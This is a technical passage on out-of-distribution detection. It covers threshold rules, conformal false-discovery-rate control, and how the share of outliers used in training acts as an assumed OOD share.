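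Thresholds on one fixed score do not separate three points, because lowering the threshold only adds to the flagged region. The largest flagged region that respects the cap is therefore the best choice against every OOD distribution, so the learner needs no OOD examples and the excess is zero. (If a positive share of ID scores falls exactly at the boundary, a largest region may not exist, and the rate is d/n.) ID data are thus enough to set a threshold on a given score, but choosing the best score by the Neyman–Pearson rule also requires OOD examples or assumptions about them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues work around this by training on wild data with the same kind of cap.

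The miss rate may be too high even with the best score. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS data and proposes letting the detector leave some inputs undecided while limiting both error rates among the rest. These rates also condition on the true class, so they do not depend on π. In the bell-curve example, both rates fall to 5% if the detector leaves scores between 0.09 and 1.91 undecided. That range contains about 43% of both ID and OOD inputs, so someone else would have to decide about 43% of the stream at every OOD share.

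### Limits on both error rates

A system that also classifies the inputs it accepts must balance three quantities: the fraction of ID inputs it accepts (the true positive rate, TPR), the fraction of OOD inputs it accepts (the false positive rate, FPR), and its classification error on accepted ID inputs. In the bounded TPR-FPR model of Franc and colleagues, the designer sets a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, and the best system has the lowest classification error within those limits. None of the three quantities depends on the OOD share π, so the solution does not either.

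The best system uses the ordinary ID classifier and flags x when

r(x) + μ·g(x) > λ

where r(x) is the conditional risk and g(x) the likelihood ratio. This has the same form as the cost-based rule told earlier, where the multiplier on g(x) was (ε₂ − ε₃)·π/(1 − π). Here the two limits determine μ and λ. A designer who picks the multiplier directly brings an assumed share back in. With ε₂ − ε₃ = 1, for example, a multiplier of 0.2 is right when π/(1 − π) = 0.2, or π = 1/6.

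Their bounded precision-recall model keeps the minimum on accepted ID inputs, now called recall, but replaces the limit on accepted OOD inputs with a minimum precision. Precision here means the fraction of accepted inputs that are ID. If T is the fraction of ID inputs that the system accepts, its precision is

(1 − π)·T/[(1 − π)·T + π·R_out]

and a minimum precision κ is equivalent to the condition

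R_out ≤ T·[(1 − π)/π]·[(1 − κ)/κ]

How strict a precision requirement is therefore depends on the OOD share. With T = 0.7 and κ = 0.9, the detector can miss up to 68% of OOD inputs and still meet the requirement at a share of 10.3%, but only 23% at a share of 25% and 7.8% at a share of 50%. Below a share of about 7%, it can miss all of them. An operator who wants to promise users that 90% of answered questions were within the system's scope needs this model, which requires π.

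For the artificial three-class problem, where π is 25%, the table adds Franc and colleagues' precision-recall results to the TPR-FPR results given earlier. Under both models, the system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs.

| Score for ranking inputs | Error with at most 20% of OOD inputs accepted | Error with precision of at least 90% | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio only | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.88 | 0.82 |
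| Both, fixed multiplier of 0.2 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Conditional risk only | Cannot meet the limits | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Both, tuned multiplier | 13.3% | 12.9% | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The first two rows are the same under both models because each score has only one threshold to adjust, and the requirement to accept 70% of ID inputs already fixes it. With a tuned multiplier, the limit on OOD inputs also affects the result. A precision of 90% at this share allows the system to accept 23.3% of OOD inputs instead of 20%, which probably explains the slightly lower error. At a share of 50%, the precision limit would be stricter than the 20% limit.

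A designer using the TPR-FPR model needs a sample of OOD inputs to check the FPR limit, although the ratio of OOD to ID inputs in that sample does not matter. Some pairs of TPR and FPR limits are also impossible to meet. For example, when the bell curves are 2 apart, no detector can accept 95% of ID inputs and only 20% of OOD inputs. Franc and colleagues suggest first using the ROC curve to find feasible pairs.

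### Equalising the two errors

The risk at share π is a weighted average of the ID rejection rate and the OOD miss rate, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. The minimax rule picks the threshold that makes this larger rate as small as possible. Raising the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, so with continuous scores the minimax threshold is where the two rates are equal. In the bell-curve example, that threshold is 1, and the risk is 15.9% at every share.

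This is also the threshold for someone who assumes a share of 50%, the share at which the lowest achievable risk is greatest. At a share of 1%, it does far worse than using no detector, as shown earlier. The minimax rule can be even less attractive when the two kinds of error are weighted unequally. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the rule equalises R_in and 10·R_out, which puts the threshold at 0.25. The detector then misses 4% of OOD inputs but flags 40% of ID inputs, even if it hardly ever receives an OOD input.

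Minimax regret instead minimises the largest excess over the lowest achievable risk, as in the earlier table of thresholds for different ranges of shares. If the share can be anything from 0 to 1, the largest excess is the larger of the two error rates in plain detection, so the two rules agree. They differ once the designer can narrow that range. The next table uses the range of the hand-counted shares, 1.3% to 72%, for both rules and adds the Neyman–Pearson rule with a 5% cap.

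| Rule | Threshold | Risk at 1.3% | Risk at 10.3% | Risk at 50% | Risk at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable | Varies | 1.2% | 7.2% | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Minimax | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Minimax regret | 1.36 | 8.9% | 10.5% | 17.4% | 21.2% |
| Neyman–Pearson, 5% cap | 1.64 | 5.4% | 8.2% | 20.6% | 27.4% |

Minimax regret gives a higher risk than the minimax rule at large shares but a much lower one at small shares. The rules differ even when the share is known to lie in a narrow range, such as 5% to 20%. The minimax rule then sets the threshold at 1.69 to minimize the risk at 20%, where it is highest. If the true share is 5%, the risk under this rule is 2.1 percentage points above the minimum, compared with at most about 0.6 points under minimax regret.

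For ordinary drift, minimax regret seems more sensible than minimax, because a high risk that no detector could avoid does not affect the threshold. Minimax makes more sense against an attacker who controls the share. But such an attacker can usually also choose OOD inputs that the detector accepts more than 15.9% of the time, so the ceiling no longer holds. Both rules also require the OOD score distribution, which the Neyman–Pearson rule does not need for a fixed score.

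### Capping the fraction of false flags

An operator who pays for a manual check of every flagged input may care most about how many checks are wasted. The false discovery rate is the expected fraction of flagged inputs that are ID, where the fraction is set to zero if the detector flags nothing. When the ID and OOD score distributions overlap, no useful fixed threshold can keep this rate within a chosen limit for every OOD share, because precision falls as OOD inputs become rarer.

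The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead sets the threshold anew for each batch of test inputs. Combined with conformal p-values, which measure how unusual a score is among held-out ID scores, it works as follows:

1. Train a score on part of the ID data and hold out n other ID inputs for calibration.
2. For each of the m test inputs, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as its own, add one, and divide by n + 1. The result is the input's p-value.
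3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q·k/m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.
5. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no k qualifies.

If a test input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that its p-value is at most u is therefore no more than u, whatever the shape of the ID distribution.

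Suppose a batch has ten inputs, q is 10% and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.019, 0.035 and 0.060, with the rest above 0.2. The cutoffs for k = 1 to 5 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last one below its cutoff, so the procedure flags four inputs. If ID inputs with p-values above 0.2 replaced the three inputs with the smallest p-values, the procedure would flag nothing, even though the input with a p-value of 0.035 has not changed.

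The cap holds for any π because the procedure replaces the unknown number of ID inputs with the total number of inputs. If m₀ of the m test inputs are ID, a p-value cutoff of t produces about m₀·t false flags on average. Since m₀ cannot exceed m, m·t is a safe estimate of that number. Step 4 keeps m·t divided by the number of flags at or below q, so the actual false discovery rate is at most q·m₀/m, which is q times the ID fraction of the batch.

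This sketch ignores the dependence between the p-values, which all use the same calibration inputs. If the calibration sample happens to contain few high scores, every unusual test input gets a smaller p-value. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in this setting. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that it is a kind of positive dependence under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps its guarantee.

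The threshold now follows the share without anyone supplying it. For the two bell curves and q = 10%, a very large batch with a very large calibration set gives these results:

| OOD share | Threshold | ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught | Flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.12 | 0.002% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| 10.3% | 2.84 | 0.2% | 20% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 1.91 | 2.8% | 54% | 5.0% |
| 72% | 1.68 | 4.6% | 63% | 2.8% |

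The fraction of false flags stays below 10% throughout, but the fraction of OOD inputs caught falls almost to zero as OOD inputs become rare. A detector that never flags anything also satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover the inputs that the detector accepts. When 72% of all inputs are OOD, half of the accepted inputs are OOD, which would be unacceptable for a classifier that has to answer every accepted input.

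The cap also applies to the average over batches, not to the pool of all flags. Every flag in a batch without OOD inputs is false, so the procedure can flag something in at most 10% of such batches. If 90 of 100 daily batches contain no OOD inputs, about nine of them can still produce flags, all of them false.

### Rare OOD inputs and the size of the calibration set

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), which an input gets when it scores higher than every calibration input. As Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out, the procedure can flag k inputs only if

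1/(n + 1) ≤ q·k/m

Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and q is 10%. To flag only those 10, the procedure needs their p-values to be at most 0.1 × 10/10,000 = 0.0001, which takes about 10,000 calibration inputs even if the score separates ID and OOD inputs perfectly. In general, with n calibration inputs and an OOD share of π, n + 1 must be at least 1/(q·π) to flag the OOD inputs alone. That is about 100 calibration inputs at the teledermatology share and 770 at the Reddit forum's share. The guarantee holds whatever the share is, but a designer still needs a rough estimate of it to decide how much ID data to hold out.

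With a smaller calibration set, the procedure can flag the OOD inputs only if some ID inputs happen to get equally small p-values. For 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and q = 10%, it has to flag at least ten inputs or none. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that, with a perfect detector score, it catches all OOD inputs if there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five. With 1,999 calibration inputs, it would catch all five.

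Real scores need more than this minimum. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.99, again with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test inputs. The procedure caught 43% of OOD inputs at a share of 2%, 10% at a share of 1%, and 1.3% at a share of 0.5%. AUROC predicted detection poorly. At a share of 5%, the procedure caught 49.5% of OOD inputs with one score distribution and 0.02% with another, although both had an AUROC of 0.9. When OOD inputs are rare, the procedure uses only the most extreme scores, while AUROC averages over the whole range.

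Results also vary with the calibration sample. In the simulation with a 2% share, the fraction of OOD inputs caught was 9.6% at the 10th percentile of calibration samples and 70.5% at the 90th. The cap on false flags also holds only on average over calibration samples. In another simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 1,000 calibration inputs, the expected fraction of false flags exceeded the 10% target for 31% of samples. They offer adjusted p-values that make the cap hold for most individual samples. In that simulation, one adjustment reduced the 31% to at most 2%, but detection fell from 56% of OOD inputs to 5% or less. With 5,000 calibration inputs, detection fell much less, from 61% to between 42% and 52%, depending on how strict the adjustment was.

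### Learning from the test batch

The score in step 1 comes from ID data alone, so it may measure the wrong kind of novelty. *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaDetect, which learns the score from both the ID data and the unlabelled test batch. It splits the ID data into two parts and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a mixture of the second part and the test inputs. OOD inputs occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores.

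Using test inputs in training could easily invalidate the p-values. AdaDetect avoids this by requiring a score that does not depend on the order of the inputs in the mixture. The second part of the ID data then remains interchangeable with the ID inputs in the test batch and can serve as the calibration set. Marandon and colleagues prove that the false discovery rate is at most q times the ID fraction, however badly the classifier performs.

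That bound is well below q when many inputs are OOD. At an OOD share of 50% and q = 10%, the procedure keeps false flags to 5% and misses OOD inputs that it could have flagged within the 10% limit. If the ID fraction were known, the designer could divide q by it and use the full 10%. Two variants, Storey-AdaDetect and Quantile-AdaDetect, estimate the ID fraction from the p-values instead. Storey's estimate relies on two facts: ID p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half exceed 0.5, and most OOD p-values are small. If 300 of 1,000 p-values are at least 0.5, the estimated ID fraction is (300 + 1)/500, or about 0.60, and the procedure runs with q = 10%/0.60 ≈ 16.6%. OOD inputs with large p-values raise the estimate, which makes the procedure more cautious. The false discovery rate provably stays below 10%.

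Estimating the ID fraction helps more when the OOD share is large. With the bell curves 2 apart and a perfect estimate, detection rises from 54% to 73% of OOD inputs at a share of 50%, but only from 20% to 22% at a share of 10.3%. Below that, the ID fraction is so close to 1 that estimating it has little benefit.

Learning the score has a much larger effect in experiments by Marandon and colleagues. They used six labelled datasets, with 5,000 ID inputs for training and calibration and 1,000 test inputs, of which 100 were OOD. No method's average false discovery rate over 100 runs exceeded the 10% target. The table shows the average fraction of OOD inputs caught by AdaDetect with two classifiers, and by the approach of Bates and colleagues with an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector trained only on ID data.

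| Dataset | Isolation forest, ID data only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 40% |
| MNIST | 0% | 3% | 52% |

On MNIST, where the task was to find handwritten nines among fours, AdaDetect with a convolutional network caught 93% of the nines, while a one-class detector with the same kind of network caught 3%. Using test inputs clearly helps, but the choice of classifier also matters a lot, and no classifier was best in every case. Marandon and colleagues also describe a version that chooses between classifiers by cross-validation and keeps the guarantee.

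The 10% share in these tests was favourable. In the full credit card dataset, 492 of 284,807 transactions (0.17%) are novelties, so a batch of 1,000 would contain about two. With the 1,000 calibration inputs used here, the procedure must flag either no inputs or at least ten. Marandon and colleagues list very rare novelties as a limitation, because the classifier then has too few examples in the mixture to learn from.

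### Small samples, shifted ID data and streams

AdaDetect still has to split the ID data, so training and calibration each use only part of it, and the flags depend on a random split. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use all the ID data for both steps. This could make the p-values depend on each other in ways that break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, so they use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the input is ID and is ideally much larger if it is OOD. The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure caps the false discovery rate under any dependence. They report more detections than earlier methods when ID data are scarce, including in a test that uses harmless prompts to a language model as the ID data and looks for malicious ones.

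Changes in the ID distribution are a more serious threat, because last year's calibration scores may no longer show what is unusual today. If the designer knows how the frequency of each kind of ID input has changed, they can weight the calibration inputs to match. In experiments by Jin and Candès, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure always kept the false discovery rate within its target when applied to p-values weighted this way, but nobody had proved that it must. Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that the rate can exceed the target. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration inputs, 8 test inputs and a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is 11.4%.

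Lim also bounds the excess in terms of B, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. When B·m/(n·q) is small, the relative excess over the target is at most of the order of √(B·m/(n·q)). In the idealised cases that Lim searched, it stayed below 0.17 times this root as long as B was at most a tenth of n. For n = 10,000 calibration inputs, m = 100 test inputs, B = 5 and a target of q = 10%, that would mean a false discovery rate of at most 11.2%. A designer who needs a strict guarantee can use Lim's lower target, the weighted method of Jin and Candès, or the weighted version by Lee and colleagues.

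All of these require the weights, which a designer usually has to estimate. Heavy weights also reduce detection. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that the smallest p-value an input can get rises with its own weight, so a suspicious input from a region with little old ID data may be impossible to flag. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) uses p-values designed for local comparisons, which lack the positive dependence that the standard proof needs, so it adds a further correction to the procedure to restore the guarantee.

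On a stream, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has to wait for a whole batch before it can flag anything, and the other inputs in the batch affect each decision. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the probability of flagging one particular OOD input fell from 75% in a batch of 25 to 45% in a batch of 250 when all the other inputs were ID. In the batch of 250, it rose to 70% when nine of the other inputs were also OOD. An operator who waits for a larger batch of mostly ID inputs may therefore be less likely to catch a given OOD input.

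*Online selective conformal inference* (2025) describes a method that decides on each input as it arrives and then receives the correct answer. In an example with 20 CIFAR-10 images, it flagged eight, one of them wrongly, while three established methods for online testing flagged none. Twenty images are too few to compare the methods, and prompt feedback on every input is rare in practice. A clinic may confirm a flagged skin image within weeks, but it often never finds out whether the system was right to accept the others.

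## How the ratio of outliers in training acts as an assumed OOD share

Many designers train a detector on OOD examples as well as ID data. They rarely have the OOD inputs that will appear in deployment, so they substitute a large, varied collection of other data. A network trained to separate these outliers from ID data estimates the probability that an input is OOD, and this estimate depends on the weight of outliers in training. A designer who chooses that weight therefore assumes an OOD share, often without meaning to.

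### Three ways to train with outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned a classifier on the sum

(average loss on ID inputs) + λ·(average loss on outliers)

The first loss is smallest when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability, and the second is smallest when it gives every class the same probability. The detection score is the highest class probability. For CIFAR-10, training with web images as outliers lowered the ID rejection rate from 34.9% to 9.5% at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs, which were drawn from other collections. The method remains a common baseline, for example in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

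A second approach adds a class for the outliers, so a classifier with K classes has K + 1 outputs. A third trains a binary output to distinguish ID inputs from outliers, as *AP-OOD* (2026) does for text.

### The built-in share

The binary version shows the effect most simply. Suppose a fraction ρ of the training examples are outliers and every example counts equally. If q is the predicted probability that x is OOD, the expected log loss at x is

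−(1 − ρ)·p_in(x)·ln(1 − q) − ρ·p_out(x)·ln q

where p_out is the density of the training outliers. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = [ρ/(1 − ρ)]·g(x)

The network therefore learns the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of an outlier in training. Flagging x when q exceeds 1/2 is equivalent to flagging it when g(x) > (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is the lowest-risk rule when the OOD share is ρ.

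With two outliers per ID example, ρ is 2/3. For the bell curves 2 apart, the detector's threshold is then 0.65. At a true OOD share of 1%, it flags 26% of ID inputs and its risk is 25.5%, while the lowest achievable risk is 0.95%.

When a method averages the ID and outlier losses separately, the built-in share depends on the weight between them, not on the number of outliers in the batch. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train on batches of 128 ID images and 256 outliers, average the loss over each group, and combine the two averages with the weight λ. The learned odds are then λ·g(x), and the built-in share is λ/(1 + λ). With their default of λ = 1, the share is 50%, not the 67% that the batch counts would give.

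In Outlier Exposure, λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text, so the assumed OOD shares were 33% and 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these values of λ to keep the effect on classification accuracy negligible. They tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs, an OOD share of 17%.

### Correcting the share after training

The logarithm of the learned odds, or logit, is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + ln g(x). To replace the training share with a deployment share π, the operator adds

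ln[π(1 − ρ)/((1 − π)ρ)]

to the OOD logit. The same addition works for a network with an extra OOD class and leaves the relative probabilities of the ID classes unchanged. With two equally weighted outliers per ID example and π = 0.01, the correction is ln(1/198), or about −5.3. An input with a predicted OOD probability of 90% drops to 4.3%. To stay above 50%, it would have needed at least 99.5% before the correction.

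Researchers who study imbalanced classes call this logit adjustment. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) gives the general form, which replaces each class's training frequency with its test frequency.

The correction adds the same amount to every input's OOD logit, so it doesn't change how a binary detector ranks inputs. A designer who sets the threshold from held-out ID scores can skip it. The correction matters when the system flags an input whenever OOD is the most likely class, or when it weighs the predicted probability against how harmful each kind of error would be.

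Correcting for the OOD share works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a network trained with ρ = 1/2 is overconfident and outputs twice the correct logit. After the correction to an OOD share of π = 1%, it flags inputs with a likelihood ratio above √99, or about 10, when the cutoff should be 99, so it behaves as if the share were 9%. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies a model has effectively learned can differ from the counts in its training data, and estimates the learned frequencies from the model's predictions.

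The second condition is harder to meet. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the inputs within each class have the same distribution in training and in use. This is usually false for auxiliary outliers, which are a stand-in for the real OOD inputs. Suppose the training outliers have scores distributed as N(4,1) and the real OOD inputs follow N(2,1). With a perfect correction for a share of 50%, the threshold is 2. The detector then misses half of the OOD inputs and has a risk of 26%, when 15.9% is achievable.

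The mismatch can be much larger with real images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an extra class for outliers from OpenImages, a large photo collection. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, a detector based on the extra class's probability wrongly accepted 0.05% of new OpenImages pictures but 72% of CIFAR-100 pictures. A correction for a low OOD share would make the detector accept even more of the CIFAR-100 pictures.

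Narasimhan and colleagues compared a method that learns the likelihood ratio from outliers with two that use only ID data. When the training and test outliers came from different collections, the outlier-trained method had the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve in three of ten tests. When they came from the same collection, it had the smallest area in five of seven. The training mixtures contained 90% OOD data in the first group of tests and only 10% in the second, so matching the training outliers to the test outliers seems to have mattered more than their share of the mixture.

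Training with outliers can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by over 10% on images of known classes taken under changed conditions. It improved detection on most datasets of unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits.

### Which scores keep their ranking

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, several outlier-trained methods estimate the same two quantities. One is the probability that x is ID,

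p(ID|x) = 1/(1 + λ·g(x))

The other is c(x), the probability of the most likely class given that x is ID. The methods differ in how they combine the two:

- s₁ = p(ID|x). This is the score of a binary head, or one minus the probability of the extra class. A detector trained on the energy score, which sums up all the classifier's outputs, gives the same ranking.
- s₂ = p(ID|x)·c(x). This is the highest probability among the ID classes in a network with an extra class.
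- s₃ = p(ID|x)·[c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K. This is the highest class probability under Outlier Exposure.

The third formula follows from the training targets. At any x, a fraction p(ID|x) of the weighted examples have ordinary class labels, and the rest have the uniform target. The loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average of these targets.

The score s₁ decreases as g(x) increases for every value of λ, so the built-in share doesn't affect how it ranks inputs. The share can change the rankings by s₂ and s₃. When λ is very small, p(ID|x) is close to 1 for most inputs, and both scores rank mainly by class confidence. When λ is large, the likelihood ratio affects both rankings much more.

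A classifier with ten classes receives two inputs. Input A has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and a class confidence of 0.6, so it is probably ID but hard to classify. Input B has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a class confidence of 0.99.

| Score | A at a 50% share | B at a 50% share | A at a 1% share | B at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.909 | 0.333 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| s₂ | 0.545 | 0.330 | 0.599 | 0.970 |
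| s₃ | 0.555 | 0.397 | 0.599 | 0.972 |

At a share of 50%, all three scores rank B as more suspicious than A. At 1%, s₁ still does, but s₂ and s₃ rank A as more suspicious. The order reverses at a share of about 26% for s₂ and about 30% for s₃. It reverses because the share weights one of two terms in these two scores, as it does in the combined rule for detection and classification.

A network with an extra class outputs both quantities, so an operator can correct the OOD logit and recompute s₂ for a new share. This is generally impossible with Outlier Exposure, because the network has no OOD logit. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins, with poker chips as outliers. The common side of the coin is the same for every country, so the best prediction is uniform, as it is for a poker chip. A binary head or an extra class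 can still distinguish the two.

The choice of score mattered less on ordinary benchmarks. With 95% of ID inputs accepted, a plain classifier missed an average of 60.8% of OOD inputs across five combinations of ID data and training outliers. Outlier Exposure, the extra class and a binary head that shared its network with the classifier each missed between 18.4% and 19.6%, whichever of their scores the test used.

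The better score differs between individual collections, which these averages don't show. For CIFAR-10 with an extra class, s₁ missed 2.4% of house-number images and s₂ missed 7.5%. On CIFAR-100, which is more similar to CIFAR-10, s₁ missed 72% and s₂ missed 55%. Class confidence helps most where the training outliers poorly represent the OOD data. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s₂ for unknown situations, but its ranking depends on the share.

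They also varied λ. The table shows average OOD miss rates for CIFAR-100, all with s₃ as the score.

| λ | Built-in share | Outlier Exposure | Extra class | Shared binary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 52.4% | 41.2% | 58.5% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 46.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 36.4% | 36.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 35.0% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

A low weight made detection worse, mainly on noise images and house numbers. On CIFAR-10 images, the hardest collection, Outlier Exposure missed 82% to 85% of them at every weight. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, λ made little difference to the averages, which stayed between 14% and 18%. The ranking by s₃ depends on λ even for a perfect network, so the sweep cannot separate that effect from better or worse learning. The 49.6% also seems inconsistent with the other results, which suggests chance played a part.

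Classification accuracy hardly changed in this sweep, but two newer papers report a trade-off. *GOOD* (2025), which generates its outliers with an image model, reports that raising the weight on the outlier loss improves detection but gradually lowers ID accuracy. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) reports better detection and a possible loss of accuracy. Setting λ to the expected deployment share may therefore produce a worse detector than training with a high λ and correcting the logit later.

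### What imbalance does to learning

The derivation of the built-in share assumes unlimited data. With n training examples, a detector has to estimate how ID inputs and outliers differ. If the variance within each group is σ², the estimated difference between their means has variance

σ²·[1/(nρ) + 1/(n(1 − ρ))]

For 10,000 examples, this is 0.0004σ² at ρ = 50% and 0.0101σ² at ρ = 1%, about 25 times as large. Giving each of the 100 outliers in the second case a weight of 99 gives the two groups equal total weight but adds no information about what outliers look like.

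*Few-shot 1/a Anomalies Feedback* (2023) trained a detector of damaged wooden sleepers on 1,300 normal images and a varying number of damaged ones. The AUROC was 0.946 with equal numbers and 0.910 with one damaged image for every 16 normal ones. It fell markedly at one for every 32, which left 41 damaged images. The ratio and the number of damaged images fell together, so either could have caused the drop. The test protocol in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes both small and large outlier pools so that researchers can study the effect of pool size.

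Severe imbalance can also lead a network to accept everything. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, using a model they could solve exactly. Inputs follow a multidimensional Gaussian distribution, and those beyond a hidden plane are anomalies. The learner has to find the plane's direction and its distance from the center. If anomalies are rare in training, a learner that places its plane far out and classifies every input as normal makes few mistakes. Almost any direction works for this, but only a few are close to the correct one, so noisy training tends to end in one of the many bad solutions. With more anomalies in the training data, these solutions make more mistakes.

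In a theoretical model of anomaly detection, training with anomalies at their natural frequency was always suboptimal, but an equal split between normal and anomalous examples was generally not best either. The best fraction of anomalies was slightly above 50% in some settings and below it in others, depending on the amount of data, the noise in training and the rarity of anomalies. Experiments on images were consistent with the theory. The model's anomalies are the tail of a single distribution and cluster near the boundary, where they are especially informative. This is an important difference from OOD detection, where auxiliary outliers need not cluster near the boundary.

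The best balance differs across other solvable models. *Restoring balance* (2024) finds an equal split optimal for very large datasets with well-separated classes. In *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (2024), where the minority class makes up 20% of the data, the best weight depends on the loss. If the loss counts mistakes, the minority should get more than half of the total weight. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, giving the minority no weight produced the best direction. It seems safer to tune ρ on held-out data than to fix it at 50% or at the expected share.

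### Reweighting, resampling and separate heads

A designer can change the balance between in-distribution examples and outliers by weighting their losses or by changing how many of each the network receives. In theory, both methods have the same effect on the assumed OOD share, but they can behave very differently in neural networks that train for a long time.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, with loss weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) they had no clear relation to the fraction of test images classified as dogs. A large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade one kind of mistake for another. When a linear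 model can do the same, training converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever their weights.

Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect, and the networks assigned more test images to the larger class. Loss weights did not offset this imbalance. L2 regularization (a penalty on large network weights) and batch normalization, both common training techniques, restored some of the effect of loss weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) again found that the effect of loss weights faded in deep networks, though they still corrected imbalance in traditional models.

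For a network trained this long, λ/(1 + λ) may not describe the built-in share, and a logit correction based on it could misplace the threshold. Short fine-tuning carries less risk. Outlier Exposure used 10 epochs for images and 2 for text, whereas a language model in Byrd and Lipton's experiments took over 100 epochs to settle. A designer can check the built-in share by comparing predicted probabilities with actual frequencies on a held-out mix of ID inputs and outliers in a known ratio.

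Reweighting may still help when a network cannot be given more outliers. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor, 2025) shows that, for a linear classifier with more parameters than examples, building the logit adjustment into the training loss reduces the harm from imbalance. This changes the boundary the classifier learns, while the correction after training only moves the threshold. If more outliers are available, adding them also reduces the variance.

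A separate binary head keeps ρ out of the classifier's own loss, but a completely separate network is worse at detecting OOD inputs. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests with s₃, two independent networks missed 21.4% of OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 and 41.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% for two heads on one network. A binary head can also learn from ID data without class labels. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, the binary head missed 28% of OOD inputs on average, compared with 86% for Outlier Exposure, which could use only the labelled images.

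Narasimhan and colleagues also train a classifier and a binary head together. They weight the ID and OOD losses equally, which fixes the OOD share built into training at 50%. They bring in the costs and the deployment share only when they combine the two outputs, so an operator can change the assumed share without retraining either head.

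## Learning from unlabelled deployment data without knowing the OOD share

A designer who trains with auxiliary outliers has to guess what OOD inputs will look like. A deployed system receives the real ones, but mixed with ID inputs and without labels. These wild data have the density

p_wild(x) = (1 − π)·p_in(x) + π·p_out(x)

and the designer knows neither π nor p_out. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, argued that a detector can learn from such a mixture by ordinary two-class classification. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, developed the theory and showed that the method does not need an estimate of π.

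### Why the share drops out

Dividing the mixture by p_in gives

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π·g(x)

where g is the likelihood ratio of OOD to ID data. The right-hand side is a straight line in g with slope π. For any π above zero, an input with a larger g also has a larger wild-to-ID ratio, so the two ratios rank all inputs in the same order.

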